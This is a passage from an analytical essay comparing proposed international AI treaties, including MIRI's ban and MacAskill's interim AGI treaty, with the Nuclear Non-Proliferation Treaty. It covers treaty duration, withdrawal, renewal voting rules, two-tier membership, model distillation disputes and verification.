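MIRI intends its proposed ban to end when superintelligence is no longer so dangerous. The report suggests conditions for this, such as a field of safety research with years of success and a cautious development project under global monitoring, but the treaty's article on duration does not include them. Lifting the ban would take an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep it in force for every member, even if most of the others wanted to end it.

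A member could leave by citing "extraordinary events", as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. This addresses the problem North Korea exposed when it used its years as a member to prepare for leaving. It also means that a country with a legitimate grievance could leave only by giving up much of its computing industry.

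MacAskill took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed a larger majority. The United States got a quick agreement on favourable terms in exchange for promising to negotiate definitive ones later.

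*Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a further reason for a temporary arrangement. If AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. It would be safer if its founders had written an "explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement" and left the permanent one for later.

MacAskill's draft treaty is explicitly interim and requires definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The deadline would therefore be 2045 if AGI were developed after 2040 or never. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The committee's finding could start the five-year period, but the draft does not specify who would appoint its members.

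The draft also does not specify who would negotiate the definitive arrangements or how many votes they would need. If governments adopted the arrangements by amending the treaty, two thirds of the votes would be required, and the United States could block any version it disliked.

The draft also does not say what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. If the interim terms continued, a government that liked them would have reason to let the talks drag on. If they lapsed, so would the members' promise not to train large models outside the project. The superpowers left the same gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1968, although a Soviet delegate had asked about it.

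## What the 1995 extension suggests for a temporary AI agreement

Governments that wanted a temporary agreement on AI would have to settle the same questions that American and Soviet diplomats faced in 1967: how long it should last, who decides what comes next, and what happens if nobody decides. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a well-documented case of a two-tier agreement that reached the end of its term, but it is a single case about a different technology, and some writers think little can be learned from it.

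### Is AI too different?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A state either has the bomb or does not, but it can have slightly better or slightly worse AI, so a treaty has no single step to forbid. Above all, AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest to such an ingredient, but smugglers have taken them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

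Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that peaceful AI cannot be separated from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, so a treaty between states would have to reach private developers. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

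Klyman and Piliero draw too clear a line between civil and military nuclear work. They say separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but West Germany, Japan and Italy joined the treaty on the understanding that they could do it for their power industries. The treaty itself never drew a clear line, and its inspectors counted nuclear material without trying to judge intentions.

An AI agreement would therefore need something to count, and most replies to the sceptics propose chips. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that chips are a finite physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track chips as they track weapons-grade uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,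 reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Baker argues that by concentrating on hardware, inspectors could make checking AI no harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have managed. But chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to find than uranium, and a stolen or published model can spread without any chips crossing a border.

Horowitz and Kahn argue persuasively that export controls only buy time, and that the question is how to use it. But this is a better argument against a permanent agreement than against a temporary one. If the leading states expect to lose their advantage in chips within 10 or 15 years, they have a reason to offer other states something in return for restraint now, and those states have a reason to refuse to make a permanent promise.

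The differences between uranium and software affect what inspectors can check and how quickly the distinction between the two tiers blurs. They have much less effect on how governments vote on an unequal agreement, which depends mostly on what each government was promised and what it would lose.

A more serious difficulty is political, because Washington and Beijing have no understanding about AI comparable to the one the superpowers reached about nuclear weapons. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues also recall the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

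### How distillation blurs the tiers

In 2026 the United States and China quarrelled over distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Chip controls do not stop this way of catching up. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples for training a model made by Alibaba. A developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

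On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called the practice the core of the companies' development strategy. They said the companies spread requests across many accounts and used proxies to get around restrictions. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's count of at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models that it attributes to four Chinese firms.

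China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, calling the accusations groundless, describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatening to retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The American agencies agree that developers often distil other models legitimately, but they object to the scale and intent in this case.

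People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot settle the matter. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a stronger model does or remove the need for chips. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

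Even if distillation explains only a small part of the gap, it is a problem for a two-tier agreement, because several proposals would compensate the lower tier with access to frontier models over the internet, and a state could use that access to train its own models. An agreement would have to specify whether members may train on the answers they pay for. The two governments discussed this in Chengdu in July 2026, and the Chinese side made no concrete commitment.

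Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that governments supplement chip controls with limits on the computing power available for training and restrictions on who may query a model, what they may ask and how often. Evading all three kinds of control would be much harder than evading chip controls alone. But every limit on queries also reduces the benefit to a country that gave up its own frontier models in return for access.

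### What sharing nuclear technology achieved

The nuclear powers also tried to trade benefits for restraint. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series by Hatz and a co-author, examines the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, under which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. The series credits the programme with helping to create the IAEA and the norms of nuclear trade, but finds that it also sped up the spread of weapons in some cases.

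India is the clearest of those cases. It relied on foreign help from its first reactor onwards, and the plutonium for its 1974 test came from its second, CIRUS (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish it, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. Hymans (2011) disagrees, arguing that such help often held back the weapons capacity of developing countries.

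Whichever of them is right about the average effect, most recipients did not build a bomb. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to make nuclear weapons had yet resisted doing so, as quoted by Robichaud in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Today 32 countries run nuclear power plants and nine have nuclear weapons, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank that wants similar controls on chips.

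That is somewhat encouraging for sharing AI, but most governments had little use for a bomb, whereas nearly all of them want better AI. Hatz and the co-author also stress that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, so nobody can easily share the safe part and keep back the rest. They propose "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue unless tests show that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold. The threshold would apply to every state, including the frontier states, but it requires tests that governments trust, and according to the series, verifying the safety of advanced AI is still very difficult.

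### Who belongs in the upper tier

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited its upper tier to states that had tested a nuclear device before a date that had already passed. This prevented a race to qualify, but it also permanently excluded every other state. India's refusal to join is the main evidence that this exclusion did harm, but only moderate evidence, because India had other objections that a later date would not have resolved.

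A closed list would probably cause more trouble in an AI agreement than it has in the NPT. A country could reach the frontier in the sixth year of the agreement, through its own research or with the help of distillation, and the agreement would have no category for it except violator.

The opposite approach is to admit any state that reaches a certain level of ability. That would be fairer, but it would reward the behaviour the agreement is meant to discourage. If the 1968 treaty had admitted every state that tested a bomb, it would have given states a reason to test one.

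A threshold based on conduct avoids this. Under Belfield's proposal, for example, a country qualifies by regulating its AI companies properly. The closest nuclear precedent is the rule that buyers must accept inspection of their whole nuclear programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived that rule for India in 2008 under American pressure, so powerful members may bend such a rule for a country they favour. No nuclear agreement has let states into an upper tier for good conduct, so the history is little help in judging whether doing so would work.

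### Dates and checks

The frontier states would have to promise something too, and the nuclear record is more useful on this point. Negotiators met the one disarmament deadline set in 1995, for the test ban, while the talks on bomb material, which had no end date, have produced no treaty. But most of the nuclear powers were already comfortable with the test-ban date, so the deadline may have mostly reflected a willingness they already had. Arsenals also shrank considerably without a deadline.

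The evidence for outside checks is stronger. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while the convention was in force, and defectors exposed the program. Inspections are not enough, as Iraq showed before 1991, but they at least give other governments findings to act on. The five nuclear-weapon states have never had to accept inspection of their disarmament, and arguments over whether they are complying with Article VI have lasted half a century.

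The promises in an AI agreement could be specific enough to measure. "Members shall cooperate in sharing the benefits of AI" would probably be as easy to evade as the treaty's article on nuclear energy, which sets no amount. A promise that each frontier state will supply other members with computing power equal to 50,000 H100 chips by the end of the third year would be much harder to evade. Inspectors could check the delivery, and the other members would know before any renewal vote whether it had arrived.

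### One hundred states and a ten-year term

The treaty's drafters did not specify what would happen if the 1995 conference reached no decision, and a hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 states, four of them frontier states, sign a ten-year AI agreement. The other 96 promise not to train models above a certain size. In return, the four accept a higher limit on their own models and give the other states access to those models. Decisions need a majority of all members, as in 1995, which means 51 votes. The four want the agreement to continue.

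| When the ten years end | What the four need | Who can bargain in year nine |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement lapses unless 51 states vote to extend it | 47 votes from the other 96 | Any 50 of the others, by withholding their votes |
| The agreement continues automatically, with no vote | Nothing | Only a state whose withdrawal the four fear |
| The agreement continues unless 51 states vote to end it | At least 46 of the other 96 not voting to end it | The others, if 51 of them might vote together |

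The same opinions can produce different results under different rules. If 45 states want to continue, 40 want to stop and 15 stay away, the agreement ends under the lapse rule and survives under the other two. Absences help the side that does not have to gather votes. If ten of the 96 are absent, the four still need 47 votes from the others to prevent a lapse, but only 86 states are left to provide them. Under the objection rule, the opponents need 51 of those 86 votes, so the agreement survives if 36 of those states do not vote to stop.

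In 1995, supporters of making the treaty permanent campaigned and made promises because they needed 90 votes. When no vote is required, the default outcome takes effect if no one acts, as it did when New START expired.

The lapse rule gives the lower tier the most bargaining power only if its threat to let the agreement lapse is believable. Suppose eight of the 96 could train a frontier model within two years of being released, and the other 88 could not because they lack the chips. If the agreement lapsed, the 88 would gain no ability they could use, and they would lose their access to the models, the limit on the four and the promises of the eight. The four would know this and could expect to win 47 votes from the 88 with small concessions. The eight would have a good alternative to the agreement but only eight votes, so they would do better to threaten to leave. The states nearest to a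 frontier model could then win more in year nine than a majority of poorer members, much as North Korea won direct talks with Washington by threatening to withdraw.

The drafters could require that at least five of those eight approve an extension. That would prevent the four from buying a majority made up of states that gave up very little. But it would let four of the eight end the agreement for everyone by withholding approval, and give other states a reason to develop enough AI to join the group.

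Automatic continuation would protect the members from accidents, such as the pandemic that delayed the 2020 Review Conference. But lower-tier members could not use a vote on duration as leverage, and would depend on review meetings of the kind that have failed three times in a row.

The objection rule falls between these. The 51 votes would be hard to find, but the four would want to avoid a large protest. For the same reason, supporters of permanence in 1995 kept negotiating even after they had enough signatures to win. The evidence suggests that the upper tier can still be pushed to make promises before a vote it expects to win, though mostly modest ones.

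All three rules apply to the agreement as a whole, so the 96 can punish the four only by risking their own protection. The drafters could instead set a separate default for each limit. If fewer than 51 states voted to renew, the limit on large models would continue for all 100, but the four would lose their higher limit and have to accept everyone else's. A state could then withhold its vote without losing its neighbours' promises, and the penalty would fall on the states whose promises were in doubt. The nuclear-weapon states never faced such a rule, so there is no evidence on how it would work. The four would probably resist it when the agreement was drafted, and could withdraw in year ten if they lost the vote.

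### Who gains by waiting

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Barbara Koremenos modelled states that do not know how the gains from an agreement will be divided. In her model, the less certain they are, the more they want a limited term and a chance to renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a similar idea on a random sample of agreements and found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater. Onderco applies this to the nuclear case in *Networked Nonproliferation*. The idea also fits AI, since few governments can predict who will profit from the technology in ten years. These studies explain why states ask for an end date, but they do not show that the weaker states do well when it arrives.

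A fixed term may not give weaker states more leverage at renewal. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts rules that make leaving costly. If AI makes the frontier states richer and better armed every year, they will be stronger at renewal than at signing, so the other states should get their most valuable terms into the original text. Nuclear history is consistent with this. Italy and the other allies won the 25-year limit when the superpowers needed their signatures. In 1995, the governments that wanted leverage faced an American campaign for indefinite extension, and the United States no longer had a rival superpower. But this is a single example, and the allies' own wishes had changed by then.

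The timing of benefits matters for the same reason. The nuclear powers made their concessions on security assurances and testing just before the 1995 conference, and had little reason to make more once the treaty was permanent. If benefits were due in year eight, the lower tier could check that it had received them before it voted. If benefits were promised for after the vote, like those promised in 1995, members would have no similar vote to enforce them.

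The form of the benefits matters too, though there is less nuclear evidence on this point. A country keeps a reactor once it is built, but a company can quickly cut off access to an online model. A country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American models would hesitate to vote against the United States in year nine. Lower-tier states therefore have good reason to ask for chips, data centres and trained engineers. Frontier states have equally good reason to prefer offering access they can withdraw, since Fuhrmann's findings suggest that lasting help can also build the capacity they want to limit.

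### Preparing for the last day

The drafters of 1968 understood the drawback of an end date. Foster warned then that governments would prepare to go nuclear as soon as a deadline had passed. The argument looks stronger for AI, because preparation would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. A member could build data centres, buy chips and train engineers for lawful purposes, then begin a forbidden training run the day after the agreement ended. A country that already had the chips and staff could train a large model in months, whereas Italy or Japan would have needed years to test a bomb.

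The nuclear evidence for this effect is weaker than the argument for it. Members did not generally rush to prepare before 1995, but few of them wanted a bomb anyway. The test ban is a closer parallel. China and France hurried to complete their tests before the ban was ready, which shows that governments arrange their programmes around legal dates. The frontier states might do the same. If the agreement limited all four, each would have reason to be ready before the others.

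Some remedies are available. Under the objection rule, nobody would know the agreement was ending until members had voted, and the drafters could add a year's delay after a vote to stop. The limits could also rise in steps over two or three years, so that no single day would be worth preparing for. Inspectors would need to count chips as well as training runs to detect preparations. These remedies don't resolve Horowitz and Kahn's point about substitution, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips will use the term to learn to make them, and a longer term makes it more likely to succeed.

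A 25-year term looks very long against current AI forecasts. An agreement signed in 2027 would run until 2052. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers soon, while others expect a much longer wait. If this happened within a few years, a 25-year agreement would be out of date almost at once. If it happened in 2040, the agreement would still have 12 years to run. A ten-year term would also be too long in the first case, and in the second it would end too early, in 2037. The drafters could therefore tie renegotiation to events as well as to a date. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes one version, in which AI crossing agreed thresholds would oblige the United States to pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties.

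### Changing the rules midway

An AI agreement would need amending before its term ended because the technology changes so quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended because so many governments can block a change, and members have instead added political promises that governments could later drop. The veto has also protected the states without nuclear weapons, since the nuclear-weapon states could not impose new duties on them by majority vote. But it has kept the disarmament article as vague as it was in 1968.

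Drafters of an AI agreement could make its technical limits easier to change than its basic bargain. As in MIRI's draft treaty, a small expert body could quickly adjust the limit on training runs, subject to later approval. Changes to membership, benefits, voting or duration would need broad support. In the example of 100 states, such a change might need 67 votes, including those of at least three of the four frontier states. No frontier state could then block a change alone, but any 34 of the other members could block one together.

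The United States or China would probably not accept an amendment it had voted against. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with this by binding only the members that ratify an amendment. In an AI agreement, that rule could leave one frontier state at the old limit while its rivals accepted a lower one, and the rivals would then have little reason to keep to the lower limit.
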